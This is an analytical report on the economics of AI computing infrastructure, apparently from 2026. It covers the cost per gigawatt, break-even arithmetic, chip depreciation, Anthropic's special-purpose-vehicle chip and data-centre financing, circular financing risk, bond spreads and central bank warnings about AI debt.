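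OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. In late 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years, but in February 2026 the company told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The lower figure covers a shorter period and may leave out options that OpenAI need not use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and testimony by its president, Greg Brockman, that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and records a share of its losses. Microsoft's accounts for the third quarter of 2025 imply that OpenAI lost roughly $12 billion in that quarter.

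Adding the developers' promises to Bloomberg's $3 trillion would count much of the same capacity twice, because when Anthropic commits to pay Google for computing, Google orders chips to supply it. The overlap also links the companies' risks. Anthropic has pledged at least $390 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, SpaceXAI and Microsoft, and if it could not pay, they would still owe their own suppliers and landlords.

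### The price of a gigawatt

Nvidia puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at up to $50 billion. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design costs about $240 billion, or $24 billion per gigawatt. Part of the difference comes from what counts as a gigawatt.

| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | Buildings | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's design, counting all power | $24 billion | $9 billion | $15 billion |
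| The same, counting only IT power | $32 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion |
| The same, adding networks inside the sites | Up to $36 billion | $12 billion | $24 billion |
| Nvidia | Up to $50 billion | About $10 billion | About $40 billion |

Dividing the cost by the design's 7.4 gigawatts of IT power, instead of the full 10, closes about a third of the gap. Epoch AI's server price may also exclude the networks inside each site, which would add as much as $26 billion to the cost of the whole design.

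The split in the last row uses the estimate in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. On that basis, the two estimates give nearly the same cost for buildings and differ mainly on equipment. At the power use per rack that Epoch AI assumes, one gigawatt of IT power runs about 6,900 racks. Nvidia's figure then works out to $5.8 million for each rack and its share of the network, compared with about $3.5 million in Epoch AI's design. Newer racks probably explain much of the difference, because they are more expensive and do more work per watt. Nvidia also gives its figure as an upper limit and sells most of the equipment, so $36 to $50 billion per gigawatt is a reasonable range.

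### A worked example

We can estimate what a one-gigawatt site would have to earn from Nvidia's figure of $50 billion, with $40 billion of equipment that lasts five years and $10 billion of buildings that last 20. The owner pays 8% interest on the full amount. The site draws 1.35 gigawatts, including cooling and losses, and electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour. Staff and maintenance cost 2% of the purchase price each year. The interest rate, electricity price and maintenance share are illustrative round numbers.

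The level yearly payment that repays an amount C over n years at interest rate r is

payment = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This gives 40 × 0.08 / (1 − 1.08^−5) = $10.0 billion a year for the equipment and $1.0 billion for the buildings. The site uses 1.35 × 8,760 = 11,826 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, which costs $0.7 billion. Maintenance and staff cost another $1.0 billion. The owner therefore needs $12.7 billion a year to break even.

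It has to earn all of this from the capacity that customers use. If they use 80%, each gigawatt in use must bring in $12.7 billion / 0.8 = $15.9 billion.

| Equipment life | Capacity in use | Yearly revenue needed | Revenue per gigawatt in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | $12.7 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 3 years | 80% | $18.2 billion | $22.8 billion |
| 5 years | 60% | $12.7 billion | $21.2 billion |
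| 3 years | 60% | $18.2 billion | $30.4 billion |

Chip life affects the revenue a site needs far more than the price of electricity does. Shortening chip life from five years to three raises the required revenue by 43%, while raising the interest rate from 8% to 12% adds 11% and doubling the electricity price adds only 6%. Developers accept expensive on-site power if it lets them start sooner, because an idle gigawatt of chips costs its owner more than $10 billion a year, while its electricity would cost $0.7 billion. With the lower purchase price of $36 billion, the site breaks even at $8.6 billion a year.

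The example assumes that revenue stays level for five years. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so rents for old chips might fall by about 23% a year as new ones compete with them. To break even, the site would then need revenue of $19.4 billion in its first year, falling to $6.8 billion in its fifth. The owner would depend heavily on the first two years, so a delay in opening would be very expensive.

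OpenAI's actual payments are close to the base case. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, so it probably averaged 1.1 to 1.25. Its $16 billion bill works out to $13 to $14 billion per gigawatt. That suggests cloud companies charge enough to recover their costs if the equipment lasts about five years, though much of OpenAI's capacity used older and cheaper chips than Nvidia's figure assumes.

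The developer has to earn more than its computing bill. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was about $10.5 billion a year for each gigawatt, less than the base case requires even before salaries. Anthropic is earning much more per gigawatt. It had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5 to 6 by the end of 2026. If its capacity grew at a steady rate, it had 3.1 to 3.5 gigawatts in the middle of the third quarter and earned revenue at a yearly rate of $19 to $22 billion for each one. That would cover the cost of computing even if the chips last only three years, but leave little for anything else. Anthropic warns in its filing, however, that it may have to cut its prices, and it had already given up about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters through cheaper new models and discounts.

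### How long a chip keeps its value

In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft depreciated most of their servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon had shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that the companies were overstating their profits by assuming such long lives for equipment with a two-to-three-year product cycle. Depreciating the $40 billion of equipment in the example over three years instead of six would raise the annual expense from $6.7 billion to $13.3 billion.

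Most chips still work after three years, so the dispute is about how much they can still earn. Once the owner has paid for the equipment, running the example site costs only $1.7 billion a year. As long as revenue exceeds that, switching the chips off would lose money. But a site with a fixed power supply can also replace them. Computing per megawatt at the largest sites has risen by about 40% a year, so three-year-old chips do only about a third as much work as new ones with the same electricity. Replacing chips that still work therefore makes sense sooner when power is scarcer.

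Rental prices in 2026 have supported the longer chip lives. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% that year, when old chips should have been getting cheaper. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, which opened in 2024, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, so the rent is at most $50,000 a year per H100 equivalent, and less when the Colossus 2 capacity is included. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. In the third quarter, short-term computing capacity still cost significantly more than capacity under long contracts.

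These prices show that demand exceeded supply in 2026. They are weak evidence of what a chip bought now will be worth in its fifth or sixth year, because a shortage keeps old chips valuable only while it lasts. The trillions of dollars of equipment on order will add supply, and if demand grows more slowly than the companies expect, rents for the oldest chips are likely to fall first. Burry's argument would then look much stronger, although rents have risen so far.

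### Training and serving users

Company accounts do not show how much of this spending is for training. A chip can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and companies record its purchase as capital spending either way. Google told investors that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about half of its computing to choose posts and advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing, including the AI laboratories within Google and Meta, used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

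Anthropic's filing comes closest to separating the cost of serving customers from the cost of research computing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing bill was about $9 billion, and serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion. Subtracting one from the other leaves $6 to $7 billion, or roughly 70% of the bill, for research, training and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Kahn reports another $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure for research, but that is more than the entire computing bill, so it must include other spending. It is probably the whole research budget, including salaries.

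Even that share is much larger than the cost of training any one model, because research computing also covers experiments, failed runs and synthetic data. No company in these accounts reports the cost of a final training run. A developer short of money could cut experiments or slow its customer growth before it reduced its largest run. It could instead give more computing to paying customers, and training might then slow down while total spending continued to rise.

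## Loan documents: how lenders finance a developer's computers and buildings

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) takes both figures from the company's prospectus. Other companies buy the chips and put up the buildings, mostly with borrowed money, and the lenders expect Anthropic's rent to repay them. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of this debt: $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for five data centres.

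### The chip vehicle

Google and Broadcom developed the TPUs that Anthropic wanted, but neither wanted to keep them on its own balance sheet. Anthropic could not borrow enough from banks because it had no credit rating, according to Financial Times sources cited in The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. The companies therefore used a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which is a company that exists only to own one set of assets, contracts and debts. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, announced the deal in June with Broadcom and another investment firm, Blackstone. It covers more than 1 gigawatt of computing and works as follows:

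1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. The vehicle borrows $34.5 billion on the strength of that lease.
3. The lenders pay out the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.
4. The vehicle buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic.
5. The vehicle uses the rent to pay interest and to repay all the debt within five years.

Lending in stages protects the lenders, because at any time they have lent roughly what the delivered racks cost. But they must also keep money ready before it earns full interest. 张's *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单* reports that some investors turned the deal down partly for this reason. If the average interest rate is about 6%, level payments on the full amount come to $8.2 billion a year, about an eighth of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

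The debt has three classes, and the vehicle must repay the senior ones, A1 and A2, before the junior one, B. Apollo's finance business, Atlas SP Partners, set up and owns the vehicle, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*. The list of buyers in this table comes from 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*.

| Class | Amount | Yearly interest | Broadcom's support | Known buyers |
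|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Banks |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | — |
| Owner's equity | $0.8 billion | None | No | Atlas SP Partners |

Broadcom's support is a backstop, a promise to cover part of the loss only if Anthropic stops paying rent and the racks then sell for less than the vehicle owes on A1 and A2. Broadcom can also take over the lease itself. Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* that Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion in its June quarterly report, which called Anthropic only "a customer". This figure does not subtract what the racks would sell for. The exposure will grow as racks arrive and shrink as Anthropic pays.

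Suppose Anthropic defaulted while the vehicle owed the full $34.5 billion, and the racks sold for $15 billion. All of that money would go to the senior A1 and A2 investors, and Broadcom would pay the other $15 billion owed to them. The B investors would lose $4.5 billion, and Atlas would lose its $0.8 billion. The senior investors would lose money only if the racks sold for less than $1 billion or Broadcom could not pay.

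The debt shrinks every year, so the size of any loss depends on whether the chips lose value faster than the vehicle repays its lenders. The next table assumes that the racks cost $35 billion and all arrive at once, and that the vehicle repays all three classes at the same pace. A 23% annual fall in value matches the earlier estimate for rents on old chips.

| Default after | Senior debt left | Value of racks, falling 23% a year | Value of racks, falling 50% a year | Broadcom's payment with the faster fall |
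|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $24.7 billion | $27.0 billion | $17.5 billion | $7.2 billion |
| 2 years | $19.0 billion | $20.8 billion | $8.8 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 3 years | $13.1 billion | $16.0 billion | $4.4 billion | $8.7 billion |
| 4 years | $6.7 billion | $12.3 billion | $2.2 billion | $4.5 billion |

If the racks lost value at the slower rate, selling them would always cover the senior debt, and Broadcom would pay nothing. At the faster rate, Broadcom would pay at most about a third of its stated maximum. But Cape Fear Advisors notes that the companies' filings include no resale value for the chips. Anthropic would also be most likely to default when demand for AI computing was weak, which is when used racks would be hardest to sell.

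### The price of support

The B investors get 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 investors. On $24 billion, that difference is worth

24 × 0.0275 = $0.66 billion a year.

The gap falls as the vehicle repays the debt, and with level payments it totals about $2 billion over five years. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on what Broadcom's support is worth to these investors. A2 is also repaid before B. Investors would have accepted less than 8.5% on A2 even without Broadcom, because the B investors would still have absorbed the first $4.5 billion of losses.

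The bound has weak points. Investors who lent $4.5 billion without support might not have lent $30 billion on similar terms. If Broadcom took over the lease after a default, its rent could also repay the B investors. 董 reports that the vehicle sold B at full price, while 张 reports 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, which would make the true yield slightly higher than 8.5%.

Even so, $2 billion is only about 6% of the order's value. For Broadcom, the backstop is like a discount of that size that uses no cash unless Anthropic defaults. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of such guarantees in March 2026, according to 张, but Nvidia was already using similar support to sell its chips. Campbell and Pau of The Information consider the deal a bigger gamble for Broadcom because it has much less money than Nvidia.

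### Five data centres

Anthropic gets buildings for its chips through Fluidstack, a company that develops and runs data centres. At each of five sites, a project company borrows to build the data centre and then owns it. Fluidstack rents the finished capacity and supplies it to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The last column of the table is calculated from the debt and critical IT power listed by Epoch AI.

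| Site | Developer | Critical IT power | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70 billion | $13.3 million |
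| **Total** | | **1,428 MW** | **$15.18 billion** | **$10.6 million** |

Debt per megawatt leaves out the money developers put in themselves, so it isn't the full cost. River Bend and Meridian Arc may cost more to build than the other sites, or their developers may have borrowed a larger share of the cost. The chip vehicle borrowed at most $34.5 million per megawatt. Together, chips and buildings carry about $45 million of debt per megawatt, or $45 billion per gigawatt, which is within the earlier estimate of $36 to $50 billion for the full cost.

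The buildings can hold more chips than the vehicle is buying. Anthropic's prospectus describes a strategy of securing data centre space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". The company orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so it can choose its chips after construction has begun.

At Lake Mariner, TeraWulf has committed to fund the work needed to complete the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf delivers it, under a ten-year lease that Fluidstack can extend twice, by five years each time. Google's support for each building starts when that building's lease starts. If Fluidstack then misses its rent, Google can either pay the rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In exchange for its support, Google received rights to acquire shares in TeraWulf.

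Lenders still charge 7.75% on this debt, two percentage points more than on A2. Epoch AI suggests they are worried about construction delays and the limits on Google's support. The interest comes to $248 million a year, or about $0.7 million per megawatt, while rent on the chips inside would be about $8 million per megawatt. A construction delay could hold up rent on both the building and the chips, because the start of the chip leases depends on when the data centres are ready, according to a person familiar with the deals quoted in The Information and cited by 张.

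### Who pays if the tenant leaves

Meta used an SPV for its Hyperion campus, but there Meta is both the tenant and the guarantor. The vehicle raised $27.3 billion, with private credit from the investment firm Blue Owl. 董 reports that the bonds trade at about the same level as Meta's own because Meta has promised to compensate bondholders if it leaves early.

Cipher Digital, a former cryptocurrency miner, has used a simpler arrangement for a 100-megawatt site in West Texas. It offered $810 million of bonds in June 2026 to finish the site, which Amazon will lease for 15 years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*). The yield was about 6.25%, 1.5 percentage points lower than at Lake Mariner. This suggests lenders prefer Amazon as a tenant to Fluidstack with conditional support from Google, although the sites, developers and dates also differ. The bonds are rated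 below investment grade despite Amazon's strong credit, probably because bondholders depend on Cipher to finish the building.

| Financing | Tenant and first lease | Who pays if the tenant leaves or defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Chip vehicle | Anthropic, 5 years | Atlas and the B investors, and Broadcom up to $29 billion |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack, 10 years | Google, within limits, then TeraWulf and its lenders |
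| Hyperion | Meta, 4 years | Meta |
| Cipher's Texas site | Amazon, 15 years | Amazon under its lease, then Cipher and its bondholders |

Meta bears most of the cost if it no longer needs Hyperion. In Anthropic's deals, suppliers bear much of the cost of such a change, though they cannot control how much computing Anthropic will need.

The contracts also differ in length. The chip lease runs for five years and the Lake Mariner lease for ten, while some of Anthropic's contracts for power and data centres run for 20, with no cap on the fuel costs it must pay. The owners of buildings and power plants therefore depend on Anthropic still needing their facilities after it has replaced its first chips. They can find another tenant more easily if power remains scarce, since any developer would value a site with a working supply.

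Anthropic still uses another company's support for its payments when it signs a building lease directly. TeraWulf has announced a 20-year lease with Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, worth about $19 billion. TeraWulf expects an investment-grade company to support the payments, but has not named that company.

### A larger deal and $42 billion of notes

In October 2026 Broadcom arranged a second SPV for Anthropic, with $63 billion of financing for chips and network equipment due from 2027. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total. 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！* puts it at about $42 billion and adds that there is about $18 billion of junior debt, which Broadcom does not support and half of which comes from Blackstone.

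Broadcom promised to cover the difference between 72.5% of the unpaid lease and whatever the racks sell for. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion of the lease unpaid and the racks sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe

0.725 × 40 − 15 = $14 billion.

If the racks sold for $29 billion or more, it would owe nothing.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and Broadcom's loan of up to $42 billion could cover about a third of it, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can pay some of its quarterly rent by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes can convert into Anthropic shares.

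The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. A dollar of rent deferred for five years at 9% would therefore grow to

(1 + 0.09/4)^20 = $1.56.

At 13% it would grow to $1.90. This credit could also be hard to use in a crisis. Anthropic warns that some defaults could make much of its lease due immediately and also limit its ability to pay with the notes.

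### Circular financing

Critics describe these deals as circular financing, in which money moves between a supplier and a customer that have other financial ties. In an extreme case, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on that chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

Much of Anthropic's financing is ordinary vendor credit. Manufacturers have long helped customers borrow to buy expensive machines, which is sound if the customer earns enough from them to repay the loan. Anthropic's revenue almost covered its operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, and its two chip vehicles raised their money from outside lenders. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes are a more extreme case, because Broadcom would be accepting Anthropic's debt as payment for its own chips.

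The greater danger is that a single event would cause several losses at once, even if each company may look able to absorb any one of them. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that some of the companies Anthropic has to pay are also its shareholders and lenders. If demand for Anthropic's models collapsed, Broadcom would lose the company it expects to be its largest computing customer in 2027. It might also have to pay on its backstops while the racks and any notes it held lost value. Google would lose cloud revenue and part of the value of its roughly 14% stake in Anthropic, and might have to cover Fluidstack's rent.

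Banks and insurers are exposed too. Athene, which bought some of the A2 notes, needs safe investments to match what it owes its policyholders. Morgan Stanley advised Broadcom on the June deal, arranged the financing and lent money to some of the investors. KSL quotes an executive at the investment bank Rothschild & Co. describing the market as "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

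Outsiders would struggle to add up these exposures. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted 18 ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both sides named each other in their filings in only four cases. This does not mean that anyone broke the rules, because a large company can report a contract or shareholding as part of a total. A tie that matters greatly to Anthropic may therefore be too small for its partner to name.

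### Whether lenders will limit growth

Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to limit frontier computing in the near term. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors then committed to lend nearly $50 billion against future rent, including $4.5 billion without a supplier's support. Developers' revenue has grown quickly since, so they can promise more rent. Each deal also gives lenders a model contract, a market price and eventually a payment record, which should make later deals easier.

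These deals are weaker evidence of lenders' trust in Anthropic than they appear. Only $4.5 billion of the $49.7 billion, or 9%, had no promise from Broadcom or Google, and both companies profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. Some bidders for the chip debt did not see Anthropic's financial data before making their offers, according to a Financial Times report that 张 cites. They relied heavily on Broadcom's credit.

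The timing also weakens the argument. Epoch AI calls the case a good test because investors arranged much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue jumped. But the chip deal, more than two-thirds of the debt, closed around the beginning of June, and by May Anthropic's revenue was already running at more than $47 billion a year. Only the $15.2 billion borrowed for buildings could show how lenders would treat a much smaller company, and Google supported that debt.

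Anthropic is also only one borrower, and it has grown unusually fast. Lenders' willingness to finance it is weak evidence that they would finance a developer that is growing more slowly or has no chip supplier willing to share the risk. Deals that never reach the market leave few public documents, so the published cases are more favourable than the full set of attempts.

The October deal is the best evidence against these objections. Lenders took on $18 to $20 billion of debt without Broadcom's support, about four times as much as in June, and the unsupported share rose from 13% to about 30%. Investors are therefore accepting much more direct exposure to Anthropic, as Epoch AI expected. But according to 董, some of the banks nearly withdrew in the final weeks, and Broadcom had to accept higher interest rates and offer them stronger protection.

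Suppliers' capacity to help is also limited. Broadcom could lose about $115 billion on its two backstops and its notes if all three reached their maximum together and the racks were worth nothing. They are unlikely to peak together, because the June backstop will shrink as Anthropic pays its rent. Still, Broadcom had $19.6 billion of cash and $65 billion of debt in early May. The rating agency S&P called the June guarantee mildly negative for Broadcom's credit. Moody's warned that the risk would rise if Broadcom made several such deals in a short time.

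Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in this way by 2028, for Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. At the June price, the chips would cost about $700 billion. Senior debt made up 69% of the October deal. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share of the $700 billion, its guarantees would total about $480 billion. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of $115 billion in its 2027 financial year and $230 billion in 2028.

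Repayments would free this capacity only slowly. After two years of equal payments, the June vehicle would still owe 63% of its debt, so most of the guarantees from 2026 and 2027 would still be in force when Broadcom needed to offer the last ones. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore convincing for deals of one or two gigawatts. To finance 20 gigawatts by 2028, lenders would have to accept far more of the developers' own credit risk, or the developers would have to pay for more of the chips from revenue and share sales.

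## Credit prices and official warnings

Lenders usually ask for higher interest, faster repayment or more protection against losses before they stop lending, so prices and terms can show whether they are nearing a limit. In late 2026 the largest technology companies could still sell bonds at moderate cost, while smaller data centre developers had to accept tougher terms. That November, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the US Federal Reserve all warned that trouble in AI financing could spread through the financial system.

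### How much AI companies are borrowing

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $93.3 billion of bonds in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to data from the fund manager Vanguard in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Their share of new US investment-grade bonds rose from 2% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 11% in 2026.

Central banks use broader counts. The Bank of England expects AI-related bond sales by hyperscalers to exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Federal Reserve counts all debt tied to advanced computing, and found more than $680 billion of it issued by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, 2026).

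| Count | Amount in 2026 | Share of new bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard, five hyperscalers to July | $132 billion | 11% of US investment grade |
| Bank of England, hyperscalers, full year | Over $305 billion | About 8% of investment-grade companies' bonds |
| Federal Reserve, all advanced computing to October | Over $680 billion | About 31% of investment grade, excluding financial companies |

The shares differ mainly because each institution compares AI debt with a different market. The Bank of England's 8% implies total issuance of about $3.8 trillion, so the Bank probably counts bonds worldwide. The Federal Reserve includes many more AI borrowers and leaves out banks and other financial companies, which are among the largest issuers of bonds. Its 31% is AI's share of new borrowing by non-financial companies.

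Much of the new debt is in foreign currencies. By late November, Amazon had sold $63 billion of bonds in dollars and about $36 billion in other currencies, and Alphabet had sold $45 billion and about $35 billion, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Meta and Oracle had each sold $25 billion. Microsoft also sold $25 billion in October, although Brill, who manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, writes that it had not borrowed. Together, the five companies had sold about $254 billion of bonds, 28% of it in currencies other than the dollar.

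Hyperscalers issued $48 billion of bonds in European currencies in part of 2026, more than triple the total for 2025, according to Apollo's *Europe Is Financing the US AI Buildout*. Amazon and Alphabet have become the biggest corporate borrowers in the euro bond market. US technology companies have about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding but account for almost 10% of new issues, according to an ECB blog post described in Arise TV's *AI spending by US tech giants could squeeze euro bond market*. Selling in euros lets a company reach new buyers when investors in dollar bonds already hold a lot of its debt. But European companies and governments then compete with data centre projects for the same money, and the blog post warns that their borrowing costs could rise.

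### What different borrowers pay

Investors usually judge a bond by its spread, the difference between its yield and that of a government bond of similar length. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Brill puts the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s, so a typical large company pays less than 0.8 percentage points more than the government. The Federal Reserve found that corporate spreads were still below their long-run median in autumn 2026. Since its spring report, investment-grade spreads had barely changed and those on lower-rated bonds had widened slightly, according to Yicai's summary of the Fed report.

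AI borrowers have done somewhat worse than this average. Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, reports that the ECB found spreads on hyperscalers' bonds had widened relative to those on other corporate bonds. In July, investors received Amazon's $25 billion bond sale more coolly than any hyperscaler's since Meta's the previous October. Dina (2026), in *Big Tech's AI debt hits $350bn and heads to Europe*, reports that traders were selling older bonds from Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle to buy new ones. Dina thinks buyers lacked room in their portfolios rather than confidence.

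Oracle is the weakest of the five. In the same week, S&P cut its rating to the lowest investment grade because of its AI spending. Oracle's debt had reached about 2.5 times its yearly sales, and it still has $260 billion in future lease commitments. One more cut would make its bonds ineligible for many insurers and pension funds.

For individual projects, the yield depends heavily on who has promised to pay. This table compares financings from 2025 and 2026.

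| Debt | Main source of payment | Yield or interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chip vehicle, senior class A2 | Anthropic's rent, with Broadcom's backstop | 5.75% |
| Cipher's Texas site | Amazon's lease | About 6.25% |
| Hyperion | Meta's lease and guarantee | 6.58% |
| Lake Mariner | Fluidstack's lease, with limited support from Google | 7.75% |
| Anthropic's chip vehicle, junior class B | Anthropic's rent | 8.5% |

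The debts differ in length and date, so their yields are only a rough guide to relative risk. Hyperion's bonds, rated A+, yielded more than Cipher's, which are rated below investment grade. The yields also can't show how borrowing costs for one kind of project changed during 2026.

### Tougher terms in the autumn

The clearest sign of strain that autumn came in September, when CleanSpark had to offer investors "big concessions" to finance a data centre it is developing for Meta, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. The article describes bond markets as getting tough for lower-rated borrowers. Meta is one of the strongest tenants a developer can have, so if its lease was not enough to reassure lenders, they were probably worried about whether the site would open on time, or about CleanSpark itself.

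Brill reports a similar change across the market. Credit investors increasingly want faster repayment, finished buildings instead of construction sites, stronger protection in leases, and more collateral. Banks made similar demands in Anthropic's second chip financing in October.

CleanSpark and Anthropic both got their money, so lenders were charging more for risk, not refusing to lend, though abandoned deals rarely become public.

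### How a higher yield slows construction

The rent a developer receives is fixed for years, so a rise in interest rates has to come out of its margin.

Suppose a 100-megawatt building costs $1.25 billion without its chips. The tenant signs a 15-year lease that leaves the developer $126 million a year after running costs. The developer wants to borrow $1 billion and repay it in equal yearly payments over the lease. These are illustrative figures, except that the first interest rate is the yield on Cipher's bonds. At 6.25%, the yearly payment in millions of dollars is

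1,000 × 0.0625 / (1 − 1.0625^−15) = 104.7.

The rent covers this with $21 million to spare. At 10%, the payment rises to $131.5 million, and the developer is $5.5 million short every year. It breaks even at about 9.3%.

Lenders would stop well before that point, because they want a margin in case something goes wrong. If they require rent to be at least 1.2 times the payments, the payments cannot exceed 126 / 1.2 = $105 million a year. At a higher interest rate, the developer can borrow less and has to provide more of the money itself.

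| Interest rate | Yearly payment on $1 billion | Largest loan with the 1.2 margin | Developer's own money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | $104.7 million | $1,003 million | $247 million |
| 7.75% | $115.1 million | $913 million | $337 million |
| 9% | $124.1 million | $846 million | $404 million |
| 10% | $131.5 million | $799 million | $451 million |

A developer with $1 billion of its own could start four such buildings at 6.25% but only two at 10%. Construction therefore slows long before any borrower defaults. Projects with fixed-rate debt can carry on, so the slowdown first affects projects that have not started.

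Faster repayment can do even more damage. If lenders wanted their money back in 10 years instead of 15, the yearly payment at 6.25% would be $137.5 million, which is more than the whole rent and the same as the yearly payment on a 15-year loan at 10.8%. The developer would own the building free of debt for the last five years of the lease, but until then it would need other money to help make the payments.

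A higher interest rate costs a project the same whether it comes from lenders' distrust of AI or from rising government bond yields. Brill notes that investment-grade yields are near the 80th percentile of their range over the past decade, even though spreads are low. He argues that investors will keep buying partly because yields are high, but high yields also make borrowing more expensive for developers.

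Hyperscalers are much less sensitive to interest rates. An extra percentage point of interest on $305 billion of new bonds would cost about $3 billion a year, or 0.4% of the five companies' forecast capital spending in 2026. Higher yields would slow them mainly by slowing the developers that lease them buildings.

### What central banks fear

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is mainly concerned that the new financing ties more parts of the financial system together, making trouble in one more likely to reach another. It is also worried that several weaknesses could cause trouble at once, because government bond yields are near two-decade highs in several advanced economies and conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices.

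The report describes how this could happen through hedge funds, which hold large positions with borrowed money and might have to sell assets quickly in a severe shock to cut their borrowing. Morningstar explains that losses on AI shares could then make them sell government bonds too, which would raise yields for borrowers with no connection to AI. The Bank adds that AI investment may already be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) by increasing demand for capital.

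So far this has happened only on a small scale. In one week in mid-November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, though prices then partly recovered. Some hedge funds made the recent falls worse by cutting their borrowing, but the Bank found only limited effects on other markets. This finding is reassuring about a short fall in share prices, but it is weaker evidence about a long fall in AI revenue, which would affect companies' ability to pay rent.

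The Federal Reserve is more concerned that nobody knows who would bear the losses. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of data centre debt. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities. Much of this exposure is to very strong borrowers, and the total is not an estimate of likely losses. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned in a speech Lichtenberg quotes that opacity "can exacerbate selloffs", because investors who cannot tell where the risk is may sell everything.

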